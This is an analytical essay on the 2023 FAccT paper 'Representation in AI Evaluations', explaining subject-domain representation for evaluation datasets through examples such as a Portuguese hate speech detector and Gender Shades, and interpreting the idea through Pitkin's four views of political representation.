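# "Representation in AI Evaluations" (Bergman et al., 2023) and Pitkin's four views of representation

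## The paper, its question and what it takes from Pitkin

Developers test an AI system by running it on data not used in its training and counting its mistakes. The count means little unless the test data resemble the cases the system will handle in use, so people in the field usually ask for "representative" data. In *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023), A. Stevie Bergman, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues try to work out what that word requires. Seven of the nine authors were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; William Agnew was at the University of Washington and Isabella Duan at the University of Chicago. The paper appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, held in Chicago in June 2023.

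"Representation in AI Evaluations" is about evaluation datasets, the data people use to test a system rather than train it. Bergman and colleagues use the term for both benchmarks (shared tests for comparing systems) and audit datasets (tests that check a system for particular faults), because they find no clear line between them.

Bergman et al. argue that anyone who calls such a dataset representative should say what it is representative of, and of whom. One of their examples is a model that reads street signs, which its developer wants to release in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. The "what" is the range of sign types and their meanings, and the "whom" is the people who live among those signs in the four countries. Suppose the developer tests only on American signs. British signs follow a different standard, so a good score on American signs gives no reason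 to expect the model to work in the United Kingdom. The authors describe Indonesian and Japanese signs as following the American standard, so the model may well work there, but the developer still can't show that it does.

### What a poor test conceals

A gap in the test data can hide a fault that a gap in the training data caused. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She suspects that her hospital records contain too few women who had heart attacks, finds more such records, retrains the model and sees it improve. The training data caused the fault, but to notice and repair it, she needed enough women in her test data and a separate count of the errors on them. If the test data had included no women, the same faulty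 model would have scored better.

Something close to this happened with commercial face-analysis software. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A. A system that failed on every dark-skinned woman in IJB-A and no one else would still have scored 95.6%. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that the software performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women, which the benchmarks had not exposed. Suresh and Guttag call this evaluation bias. They think it works at a broader scale than other sources of bias because developers across a field build towards the same benchmark. Bergman and colleagues likewise suggest that poor test data may be a bigger problem than poor training data, and harder to detect.

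This literature often uses two similar-sounding terms, representation bias and representational harm. Representation bias is a sampling fault in which the data contain too little of some group, so the system works badly for that group. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes people, demeans them or fails to acknowledge that they exist. The image collection ImageNet shows both. About 45% of its images came from the United States, but only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it did much worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India, which is an example of representation bias. ImageNet also caused representational harm by attaching offensive labels, including racial slurs, to pictures of people. Adding more pictures from India would help the classifier recognise bridegrooms there, but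 it would not remove the slurs.

Bergman and colleagues swap the terms "representational harms" and "representational biases" in Section 2.1. They define "representational harms" by quoting a sentence about a sample that under-represents part of the population. The sentence comes from Suresh and Guttag, who use it to define representation *bias* and keep "representational harm" for stigma and stereotype. Bergman and colleagues use "representational biases" for demeaning and erasing people. This looks like a slip, because their next sentence treats representational harm in the ordinary sense, as something a model produces and that poor training data or inadequate testing can trigger. Their method doesn't depend on the labels, but a reader who follows up the citations will need to swap them.

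### Two reasons to want representation

The paper's abstract describes representation as good both instrumentally and intrinsically. It is instrumentally good because a test that covers more kinds of people and cases exposes more blind spots, which developers can then fix before the system harms anyone. It is intrinsically good because being represented is valuable in itself, and the authors describe it in their conclusion as something people may claim by right.

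A group may have a claim to consideration even when including it has little instrumental value. For example, a small Portuguese-speaking community abroad might use exactly the same hateful expressions as people in Brazil. Adding samples from that community to a test of a Portuguese hate speech detector would expose no new failures, so there would be almost no instrumental reason to include it. This would not weaken any claim its members have to consideration.

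Bergman and colleagues propose a method, subject-domain representation, that pursues the instrumental value. Its stated goal is to find as many of a model's failures as possible before release, and they devote a section to what an instrumental approach leaves out. They appeal to intrinsic value at one point, when they urge practitioners to look for groups with an "intrinsic right" to have their experiences, views and welfare taken into account. They offer no test for deciding which groups have this right.

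### A word that rarely stands alone

Part of the difficulty is that the word "representative" has several meanings. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace its history and find that it has meant a typical case, a miniature with the same proportions as the population, and, more loosely, coverage or inclusiveness. They count it among the "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words with many meanings. Some of these meanings conflict. A "user-representative" face dataset, in a phrase of Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, has equal numbers from every subgroup of users, so it is deliberately out of proportion to the population. Algorithms that reduce a large dataset to a "representative set" are designed to produce a set that resembles the original dataset, which may itself be nothing like the world outside.

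Using the word without qualification can also hide a decision about who counts. In *Middletown* (1929), their study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd said they wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". But they also said they preferred a homogeneous, native-born population, admitted that this was unusual in an American industrial city, and left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely be used without a word or phrase specifying what the data represent and in what respect. Bergman and colleagues adopt this argument and rely on it more than on anything from political theory. Their own term, "subject-domain representation", includes such a qualifier.

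### Pitkin's four views

Political theorists had met the same problem earlier. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin examines what representation is through the meaning of the word, and mostly sets aside the history of parliaments and the conduct of actual legislators. She starts from the root sense, to make present again, and distinguishes four uses of the word, which she calls views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the question associated with each view and its standard for judging a representative.

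Formalistic representation concerns how the representative got her office (authorisation) and whether the people she represents can call her to account or remove her (accountability). This view has no standard for how well she does the job. A senator who wins a valid election represents her state in the formalistic sense even if she never turns up to vote.

Descriptive representation depends on how accurately the representative resembles the represented, whether in appearance, interests or experiences. A parliament in which women hold half the seats is, in that one respect, a good descriptive representation of a country where half the people are women.

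Symbolic representation concerns the response a representative evokes in the people represented, and the standard is how far they accept the representative. A queen can represent a nation symbolically as long as her subjects see the nation in her.

A representative provides substantive representation to the extent that the policies she advances on others' behalf serve their interests. Theorists disagree about whether people's interests are what they say they want or something more objective. A rich legislator who wins a higher minimum wage for poor constituents may represent them well in this sense even though she hardly resembles them.

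The chapter titles of Pitkin's book group these views further. Descriptive and symbolic representation come under "standing for", and the substantive view belongs under "acting for". A portrait or a flag can stand for someone without doing anything, but acting for someone takes an agent, who can do it well or badly. The formalistic view fits under neither heading because it deals with how the relationship begins and how it can end.

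Pitkin never explains how the four views fit together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and they can make contradictory demands on one representative. She does think some quarrels about representation would ease if people made clear which view they meant. Chasalow and Levy give similar advice about the adjective "representative".

Chasalow and Levy follow Pitkin's classification and put "representativeness" under descriptive likeness, where one thing stands for others by being sufficiently like them. A legislature that mirrors its country and a statistical sample both represent in this way. On this reading, someone who calls a dataset representative has invoked only one of Pitkin's four views, and they stress that likeness competes with other grounds for speaking on people's behalf, such as expertise or authorisation.

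Their best illustration comes from agriculture. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours because they supposedly knew better, not because they were typical farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms, so it became important that those who reported were like those who didn't. Random sampling was eventually introduced, which made the reporting farmers more like farmers as a whole but ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers.

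### What the paper uses instead

Bergman and colleagues take very little from Pitkin. They mention her "four views of representation" in one clause of Section 2, as an example of classic work on political representation. They never name the individual views or map them onto evaluation. In Section 4, on limitations, they refer back only to "political representation" in general, arguing that fuller representation would give people control over the data as well as a presence in it. Applying the four views to a test set is therefore an interpretation that goes beyond the paper.

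"Representation in AI Evaluations" comes closest to such a step in a remark about legislatures, which cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young. A body designed to represent people's interests will look different from one designed to represent their identities, so the authors argue that the builders of a machine learning system should justify the kind of representation they choose. Pitkin's substantive and descriptive views would have been useful here, but the authors don't use them.

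They get somewhat more from Philip Pettit's *Varieties of public representation* (2010). Pettit, a philosopher, writes there about representation that gives people control over their government, and sets aside Hobbes's idea that a hereditary monarch could also represent his subjects. Bergman and colleagues borrow his more abstract account, in which representation has three parts: a representor, a representee and the relation between them. In an evaluation, the representor would presumably be the dataset and the representee the people whose words, faces or surroundings it records, so the relation would still have to be specified. They also cite him for the point that a fully representative democracy would have to include everyone and would be impractical. A test set can't contain all of reality either, so its builder has to leave things out.

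Bergman et al. illustrate omission with a photograph of deep space. To save room, a compression algorithm merges the dark pixels between the stars and keeps the galaxies sharp. This doesn't affect an astronomer who studies galaxies, but one who studies the varying shades of the dark loses the data. They conclude that "what is represented is what is valued". *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, a work of political theory written after Pitkin's, distinguishes an agent, who represents someone, from a portrayal, which represents a thing *as* something. The compressed photograph portrays the sky as galaxies with little between them. Similarly, a set of hateful posts scraped mostly from Brazilian sites would portray hate speech in Portuguese as Brazilian, whether or not anyone intended this.

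## How the paper says to build a representative evaluation

Bergman and colleagues start from the way most people build datasets and fix it in stages. They illustrate the stages with a developer who wants to release a Portuguese hate speech detection model worldwide. By their count, Portuguese is an official language in ten countries, the most populous being Brazil, Angola, Mozambique and Portugal. Many people also speak it in Venezuela, Guyana and the United States.

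### Random samples and scraped data

The simplest test set would be a random sample of Portuguese social media posts, with each country's share roughly matching its share of all the posts. Pollsters want this match because they are estimating something about a whole population. Such a sample is less suitable for testing a model, because most of the posts would come from Brazilians and use the most common kinds of speech, and people too poor to have internet access would hardly appear.

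In an invented example, a test set has 950 Brazilian posts and 50 Mozambican ones, and the model classifies 96% of the Brazilian posts correctly but only 60% of the Mozambican ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.2% (912 + 30 = 942 correct out of 1,000), and a developer who sees only this number may well release the model.

Scoring each country separately exposes the gap, but 50 posts are too few to measure it precisely. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* on *n* posts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the Mozambican posts this is about 14 points, so the model's real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 500 Mozambican posts, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

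To find out what dataset builders usually do, Bergman and colleagues surveyed papers from the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They took a random fifth of the accepted papers and added the winner of the best-paper award, for a total of 32. Of these, 34% reused or combined existing datasets and 31% collected data from the web. Claims of representation appeared in 12.5% of the papers and claims of diversity in 25%.

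Very few of the papers considered groups of people, though the survey's two counts differ. The main text lists three papers that explicitly considered groups (9% of 32), while the appendix says that 6% attempted to sample by group, which would be two papers. Perhaps one paper considered groups without sampling by them, but "Representation in AI Evaluations" doesn't explain the difference. The survey is also only weak evidence about evaluation, because its 32 papers include LAION-5B and ROOTS, which are collections for training models, and others on seismic waves and protein sequences, where it is hard to say what the human groups would be.

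Random sampling is still the best way to find out how a detector will do on an ordinary day's posts, which a set deliberately stocked with rare cases can't show. *HateDay* (2024) describes a set of 240,000 tweets in eight languages, drawn at random from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022 and labelled for hate speech. Public detectors did far worse on these tweets than on standard academic test sets, especially in non-European languages, partly because academic sets contain a different mix of targets from the hate people actually post. The developer of the Portuguese detector would want a random sample to estimate everyday performance and a different kind of set to find out where the model fails.

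### Sampling by group

The paper first recommends deciding which groups matter and then collecting data from each of them separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Bergman and colleagues use "group" loosely, for any attribute of the data that is closely associated with a group of people. Indonesian street signs, for example, can count as a group because Indonesians live among them. The people in question are data subjects, whose likenesses, words or experiences the dataset records, and they need not be the people who use the system.

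For the hate speech detector, this means collecting posts from each place where the developer will release it, because people who share a language may not share its insults. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so a detector tested only on Brazilian posts might flag a Lisbon user's complaint about the queue at the bank.

Hate speech datasets do overrepresent a few countries. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 75 of them in eight languages and traced where the Twitter users in the English, Arabic and Spanish datasets lived. Of the users it could locate, most of those in the English datasets lived in the United States or Britain, most of those in the Arabic datasets lived in Jordan, and most of those in the Spanish datasets lived in Spain or Chile. These countries had a much larger share of the datasets than of the languages'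 speakers. The English result rests on only 8% of the posts, because most lacked a usable location. The survey found only five available Portuguese datasets and didn't trace where their users lived, so it supports the worry about Brazil only by analogy.

The best-known case of sampling by group is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing benchmarks contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types. The resulting set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned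 men.

In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, whose overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and from 0.0% to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Separate scores for skin tone and gender would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 12.9% for darker-skinned people and 10.7% for women, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

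Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in pose and lighting and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They checked these separately because the European parliaments had supplied sharper photographs, which might have explained the pattern. Every mistake Microsoft's software made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

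Sampling by group also has a weakness, because the number of samples from a group is a poor measure of their variety. Suppose the developer collects 500 posts from Mozambique and 500 from Brazil, but has trouble finding Mozambican material and takes most of it from one forum. The Mozambican posts may then mostly repeat the same few insults.

### Sampling by domain

The next repair deals with variety. Bergman and colleagues use "domain" to mean the range of situations an evaluation is meant to cover, and they compare it to a territory. The evaluation's builder marks out the territory, learns what is in it, and collects cases from all over it. A narrow, well-defined domain is easier to cover than a vague one, which is why they doubt that anyone could fully cover the domain of a general-purpose model. Size alone doesn't make a domain hard to cover, though, since one white pixel is enough to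 represent an enormous white image.

Their example is CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, lay the tests out as a grid. The rows are abilities that a language task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

- simple sentences with a known right answer;
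- changes to a sentence that should leave the answer alone, such as swapping one city for another;
- changes that should push the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline.

Templates with blanks for verbs and nouns turn each idea into hundreds of test sentences.

They ran such tests on commercial software from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classifies text as positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three products failed at least 90% of the time. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, also failed simple negation tests, even though the benchmark included many sentences with negation and the models had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on them.

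A list of what to test seems to account for most of the benefit. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each, those given short descriptions of the abilities to test found 5.5, and those given the templates as well found 6.2. These averages are rough because each condition had only six people, but the jump from 2.2 to 5.5 is large.

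Bergman and colleagues admire CheckList's coverage but criticise the paper for never stating that it is about English, which readers have to gather from the examples. They invoke the Bender Rule, named after the linguist Emily Bender, which requires researchers always to name the language they are working on. They add that English itself has varieties the tests may not capture.

Their further remark that CheckList is "only designed for English" slightly overstates the software's limits. English is the default, but in the documentation published with *CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) show how to get suggested words in other languages, including Portuguese, and warn that these work less well. However, users select a language rather than a variety of it, so the Portuguese setting doesn't distinguish the Portuguese spoken in Maputo from that spoken in São Paulo. According to *Multilingual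 CheckList* (2022), writing the templates also requires native speakers, which makes the method hard to extend to hundreds of languages.

### Putting groups and domain together

Subject-domain representation combines the two repairs. The builder deliberately chooses the groups, defines the domain, and covers the variety of cases within it for each group. A street-sign evaluation would include a picture of every type of sign in every country of release. If countries light their signs differently and lighting affects recognition, each sign should also be shown lit as it is in its country.

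The variety of hate speech may differ greatly between groups. Bergman and colleagues imagine that experts find ten times as many hateful words and phrases in European Portuguese as in Brazilian Portuguese. The test set might then need ten times as many distinct hateful samples from Portugal, even though far fewer people live there.

A made-up example shows how this differs from other ways of dividing up a test set. Suppose Brazil has 100 hateful expressions and Portugal has 1,000, but Brazil has twenty times as many people. The developer can include at most 2,310 hateful posts, each containing one expression.

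| Rule for dividing the posts | Posts from Brazil | Posts from Portugal | Posts per expression, Brazil | Posts per expression, Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 2,200 | 110 | 22 | 0.11 |
| Equal numbers | 1,155 | 1,155 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Subject-domain | 210 | 2,100 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The proportional set leaves at least 890 of Portugal's 1,000 expressions untested. A set with equal numbers from each country could just about test each of them once, but it would test each Brazilian expression more than eleven times. The subject-domain set tests every expression equally often.

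Equal numbers have an advantage that Bergman and colleagues don't discuss, which is a more precise accuracy estimate for Brazil. If the model is about 90% accurate in both countries, the margin of error for Brazil is about 2 points with 1,155 posts and about 4 with 210. Someone who mainly wants to compare the two countries might prefer equal groups, and a builder who follows the subject-domain rule would benefit from setting a minimum size for each group first. The rule also gives a phrase that appears once a year the same weight as one people see daily. This helps find failures, but the overall score won't match the error rate people encounter in use.

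Bergman and colleagues differ from the "user-representative" sampling that Raji and Buolamwini called for after *Gender Shades* on two points: equal group sizes and the focus on users. The user of a face recognition system is more likely to be a police officer or a software engineer than someone whose picture is in the database. The user of a system that screens X-rays is a doctor, but a mistake harms the patient.

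The objection applies more to the phrase than to the original test set. Buolamwini and Gebru sampled the faces that the software would judge, so their groups were already groups of data subjects, though only roughly equal in size. Their set does fall short of subject-domain representation because it lacks variety. Its official portraits show cooperative people in good light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less orderly pictures. Bergman and colleagues suggest adding different lighting, poses and face shapes.

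"Representation in AI Evaluations" also considers how much harm a mistake would do. Hate speech may be especially dangerous in a politically unstable country, so a developer might collect more and better samples there and require a lower error rate before release. For acute cases, the paper raises the option of testing the model for that country alone.

### Why copies of a small group don't help

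A developer who can't find more Mozambican posts could count each existing one several times. Pollsters call this up-weighting and use it when they have reached too few people from some group. Bergman and colleagues compare it to tokenism, because the few people in the sample stand in for everyone else in their group and none of the missing opinions are added. In the invented case above, counting each of the 50 Mozambican posts nineteen times would give them as much influence on the overall score as the 950 Brazilian posts, but it would not reduce the 14-point margin of error.

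One of the diversity measures they cite makes the point precisely. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow an idea from ecology, where the diversity of a forest can be expressed as an effective number of species. The user supplies a function that rates how similar any two items are, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. (The function must also satisfy a mathematical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues.) For *n* items, the ratings fill an *n* × *n* table *K*. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

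$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right),$$

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. A set of *n* completely different items scores *n*, and a set of *n* identical items scores 1.

Duplicating every item gives a new table with 2*n* rows, made up of four copies of *K*. The score depends on the eigenvalues of this table divided by 2*n*. If *v* is an eigenvector of *K* with eigenvalue *n*λ, then writing *v* twice in a row gives an eigenvector of the new table with eigenvalue 2*n*λ, and dividing by 2*n* gives λ again. Writing *v* followed by −*v* gives the eigenvalue 0, because the copies cancel. So after the division we have the same *n* eigenvalues as before plus *n* zeros, which add nothing to the sum, and the score doesn't change. For instance, two completely different posts have eigenvalues ½ and ½ and a score of 2. Duplicating both gives ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is still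 2.

This holds when the builder copies every item equally, as she would within the Mozambican group. It fails for the pooled set if she copies only one group. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 950 Brazilian posts are the same insult and all 50 Mozambican posts are another, completely different one. A formula that Friedman and Dieng prove for combining unrelated groups gives a pooled score of about 1.22. If she copies the Mozambican posts until there are 950 of them, the score rises to 2, though she has added no new insult. Anyone who uses the score to check a test set should therefore calculate it for each group separately.

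The choice of similarity function matters just as much, because a function that compares only topics will treat two posts that attack the same minority with different slurs as near-duplicates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that give different weight to rare items, and recommends one for measuring diversity and another for detecting duplicates. All of these scores measure variety only among the items in the set, so they can't show that a kind of hate speech is missing because the builder never collected it.

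### From plan to upkeep

Bergman and colleagues offer what they call an early outline for putting all this into practice, in four steps: design, measure, build and monitor.

The developer starts by defining what the model is supposed to do and whom it will affect. For the Portuguese detector, the developer would consult experts on the language and identify the dialects, the contexts and the hateful speech of each community. Bergman et al. doubt that technical staff can do this alone and want to include people with experience of the harm.

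The developer measures existing data before building a dataset, because a usable one may already exist. To measure a dataset, the developer labels each post with its topic, length and variety of Portuguese, then compares the result with the design, either by looking through the data or by using a measure such as the Vendi Score. To build, the developer fills any gaps by finding new sources or paying people to write examples, then measures again.

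Monitoring is necessary because a test set also represents a particular time. Even a complete set of Indonesian street signs from 1985 could be useless after the country replaced its signs. Hateful slang presumably changes faster than road signs, and even the random tweets in *HateDay* represent only one Wednesday in 2022. Bergman and colleagues suggest deciding at the outset when to review the test set, perhaps every six months or whenever someone reports a bug, and revisiting the earlier steps each time.

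### Where the method runs out

A representative evaluation depends on choosing the right groups, but the paper gives little advice on how to choose them. Researchers often use age, gender, race, language and location. Bergman and colleagues trace these categories largely to censuses and discrimination law, and warn that they fit poorly outside the United States, Canada and Europe. They want builders to include the groups that the system must work for and that differ in ways relevant to the task. But a builder often has to collect data from a group before she can learn that it differs. If nobody suspects that Mozambicans insult each other differently from Brazilians, nobody will sample them separately, and the test won't detect the mistake. Consulting people from many communities reduces this risk, but only if the builder thinks of the right communities. Some communities may also not want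 to be included, because inclusion can mean surveillance.

Combining identities makes the problem harder. *Gender Shades* showed that the combinations matter, but they multiply quickly. Ten countries, two genders and four age bands make 80 groups, which require 40,000 labelled posts at 500 per group. Dividing each group into town and country dwellers doubles that. Language varies continuously from place to place, so there is no natural point to stop dividing. Bergman and colleagues say that the question of where to stop can't be "solved" and leave it to careful deliberation about the costs. They also cite the theorist Jasbir Puar, who objects that ever finer categories "infinitely multiply exclusion" and prefers to think of identity as a continuously shifting pattern. It is hard to see how a developer could act on this, since she needs countable groups to score.

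The builder also has to know when the test set is complete. She can check pictures of street signs against a country's official list. Hate speech has no such list, and people coin new insults partly to get past detectors. The claim that Portugal has ten times as many hateful expressions as Brazil depends on counts from both countries. If the experts searched harder in Portugal, the test set will overrepresent hateful expressions from Portugal.

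Ribeiro and colleagues had a similar problem with CheckList. They describe their list of abilities as "not exhaustive", and when they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the products, the team came up with tests the researchers had missed. One checked whether the software could read the sentiment in a hashtag such as "#IHateYou". Another checked whether it could recognise a complaint in "I wish it was good", which contains no negative word.

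## What Pitkin's four views ask of an evaluation

"Representation in AI Evaluations" does not apply Pitkin's four views to an evaluation, so applying them here is an interpretation. The first step is to decide who or what the representative is. Pitkin wrote mainly about people who represent other people, but in an evaluation the representative could be either the dataset or the evaluators who choose the data, run the test and decide what counts as a pass.

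A dataset can't act, so it can only stand for people, and the descriptive and symbolic views apply to it fairly directly. The substantive view, which concerns acting for people, makes sense only for the evaluators. The formalistic view also belongs with them, since nobody can hold a spreadsheet to account. For the Portuguese hate speech detector, the four views become these questions:

| View | Applies to | Question about the test |
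|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The test set | Do the posts resemble the hate speech that Mozambicans write and receive? |
| Formalistic | The evaluators | Who gave them the right to speak for Mozambicans, and who can stop them? |
| Symbolic | The test set | Do Mozambicans accept it as standing for them? |
| Substantive | The evaluators | Does what they do serve Mozambicans' interests? |

### Resemblance and its costs

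Subject-domain representation comes closest to Pitkin's descriptive view, but the resemblance it aims for need not be proportional. Pitkin quotes Mirabeau, who told the Estates of Provence in 1789 that a representative body should be like a map drawn to scale, with the same proportions as the land. The political scientist Henry Farrell repeats the passage in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter that applies Pitkin to AI companies. By Mirabeau's standard, a test set with ten times as many posts from Portugal as from Brazil is out of proportion. Such a test set is more like a walker's atlas that shows mountains at a larger scale than plains because there are more ways to get lost in them. A reader who takes "representative" to mean "in proportion" will therefore misread the score.

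There may be no data to collect about a community because its members have no internet access or no interest in the services that generate the data, or because researchers studied whoever was easiest to recruit, as behavioural scientists do with college students. In such cases, Bergman and colleagues suggest looking beyond the dataset, for instance by involving people in the design or asking whether the technology should exist.

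They also doubt that data can capture every trait. Sexual orientation and gender identity, for example, may be fluid, contested or impossible to observe. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the detector wrongly removes posts by gay Mozambicans. She can't tell from the posts who is gay, and if she guesses, she will pick a group that resembles her idea of gay people. Asking users would give her better labels, but also a list of gay users, which could put them in danger.

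Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, go further, arguing that accuracy is the wrong ultimate standard for how AI systems portray groups. Groups have no fixed boundaries and their members disagree about what represents them, so any "accurate" description favors some members' views over others'. An accurate picture can also do harm. Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women, which roughly matched the American workforce but arguably reinforced the lower status of women. A test that scored an image generator on how closely it matched the workforce would give a high score for the same pattern. Engelmann and Susser would instead judge a portrayal by whether it helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals, a standard they take from the philosopher Nancy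 Fraser.

This objection has less force against the hate speech test, which has to contain what people really post, however ugly. The point about disagreement still applies, because Mozambicans will differ over which expressions are hateful, and whoever labels the posts will decide for them.

Making a dataset resemble people also requires recording them. Bergman and colleagues point out that a person who refuses a face scan will be missing from the face database unless there is an adequate proxy. More data isn't always what a group needs. Predictive policing systems in the United States already over-represent African American communities, who have no meaningful power over how those systems work. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us" and note that data give the collector power over the whole population the data represent, including people who aren't in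 the dataset. So the better a sample resembles a group, the more the evaluators learn about the members who refused to be in it.

### Who authorises an evaluator

Nobody elects evaluators; in a company, the developer appoints them, and Mozambican users have no part in the choice. Bergman and colleagues recognize this problem and call for forms of evaluation that ensure "true consent and sovereign ownership of data by data subjects", but they give no procedure for it. They don't say who could consent for a community whose members disagree, whether consent to one test covers reuse in another, or how someone could withdraw a post from a dataset that other people have already downloaded. In their four steps, the builder consults communities to learn from them, but no step gives those communities a veto.

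They do somewhat better on accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the political theorist Jane Mansbridge with separating two meanings of accountability: explaining what one has done and why, and facing sanctions for it. An evaluator who states her groups, her domain and her reasons, as the method requires, has given an explanation. Her manager can also sanction her by dismissing her or cutting her budget, but a Mozambican whose community she left out cannot.

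Looser pressures, such as damage to a company's reputation, can still have an effect. Raji and Buolamwini found that after the *Gender Shades* audit, the performance gap between groups narrowed in the face-analysis products it had targeted. Dark-skinned women had not authorised the audit, but it probably helped them more than many authorised bodies would have.

Farrell objects to AI companies' public consultations on formalistic grounds. His example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments with a "democratic process" in which a "broadly representative group" would discuss questions such as how AI should present disputed views. The results would not bind the company. Such a group represents the public descriptively, and Pitkin had already argued that descriptive representation gives information about people but "entails neither authorization nor accountability". The public has delegated nothing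 to the group, which will probably have dissolved before anyone outside it can object. Farrell thinks many engineers sincerely like the idea because a small assembly resembles the public much as a compressed file resembles the original. More cynical people can use the group to hand over awkward decisions, and can ignore the answers they dislike.

Farrell isn't writing about test sets, but much of his argument applies to them. A perfect collection of Mozambican posts might show that the detector gets 40% of them wrong, and the developer could release it anyway. The comparison fails in one respect, because a test is meant to provide information, so a test set that provides only information hasn't failed. It would be a problem if the developer said that the test gave Mozambicans a say.

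In *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Han (2025) argue more broadly that the debate about AI and democracy relies too heavily on "mini-publics". These are randomly selected groups of citizens who meet for a limited time to deliberate. Farrell and Han prefer lasting groups that form around a shared problem and bargain over it. One of their examples, from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to share it with patients and donors' families. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

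The people affected by the kidney algorithm helped to shape its rules, which is far more than supplying information. The developer of the hate speech detector would probably struggle to copy this. The kidney algorithm served one country, and the people who cared about it met repeatedly. Portuguese speakers in ten countries have no such forum, and a ten-year process would be too slow for a test that needs review every six months.

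Other researchers are looking for a quicker method. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) builds on work with AI agents that represent people in deliberation. An agent that predicts a woman's opinions gives information about her, in Pitkin's sense, but it has no authority to speak for her unless she grants it.

### Whether people accept the claim

Some political theorists think a representative doesn't need a formal mandate. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, criticises Pitkin for treating the people represented as already known, with interests that a representative can easily identify. He thinks representation consists of claims, which audiences accept or reject. A *maker* tells an *audience* that a *subject* stands for an *object*, which is a picture of some real *referent*. One of his examples is the claim that the singer Bono (subject) symbolises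 the needs of debt-ridden societies (object) to Western politicians (audience), although nobody in those societies voted for him.

In the hate speech case, the developer is the maker and the test set is the subject. The object is something like "Portuguese speakers worldwide", and the referent is the actual speakers, with all their differences. The audience might be a regulator or a customer. The people who judge the claim need not be the people it is about, so a regulator could accept it even if no Mozambican had heard of it.

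Saward's later work deals with this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to require acceptance by "appropriate constituencies under reasonable conditions of judgment", and he insists that the represented have the final say. A developer who wanted to claim that the test represents Mozambicans would therefore have to put that claim to them, tell them what the test contains, and leave them free to reject the claim. Saward calls this kind of response "reading back" and gives the example "who are you to tell me what I want?"

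Saward and Farrell would probably agree about an evaluator who consults nobody, but they might disagree about an audit like *Gender Shades*. The audit lacked the authorisation that Farrell finds missing from the consultations, but on Saward's account its makers could still represent dark-skinned women if those women accepted the makers' claim to represent them.

The symbolic view also makes acceptance the standard, and Bergman and colleagues offer the least on this view. They warn against tokenism, and they expect that their method, along with openness about how it was applied, can create trust in the scores. But most people who read the scores are not in the data, and the method has no step where the people in the data say whether the finished test represents them.

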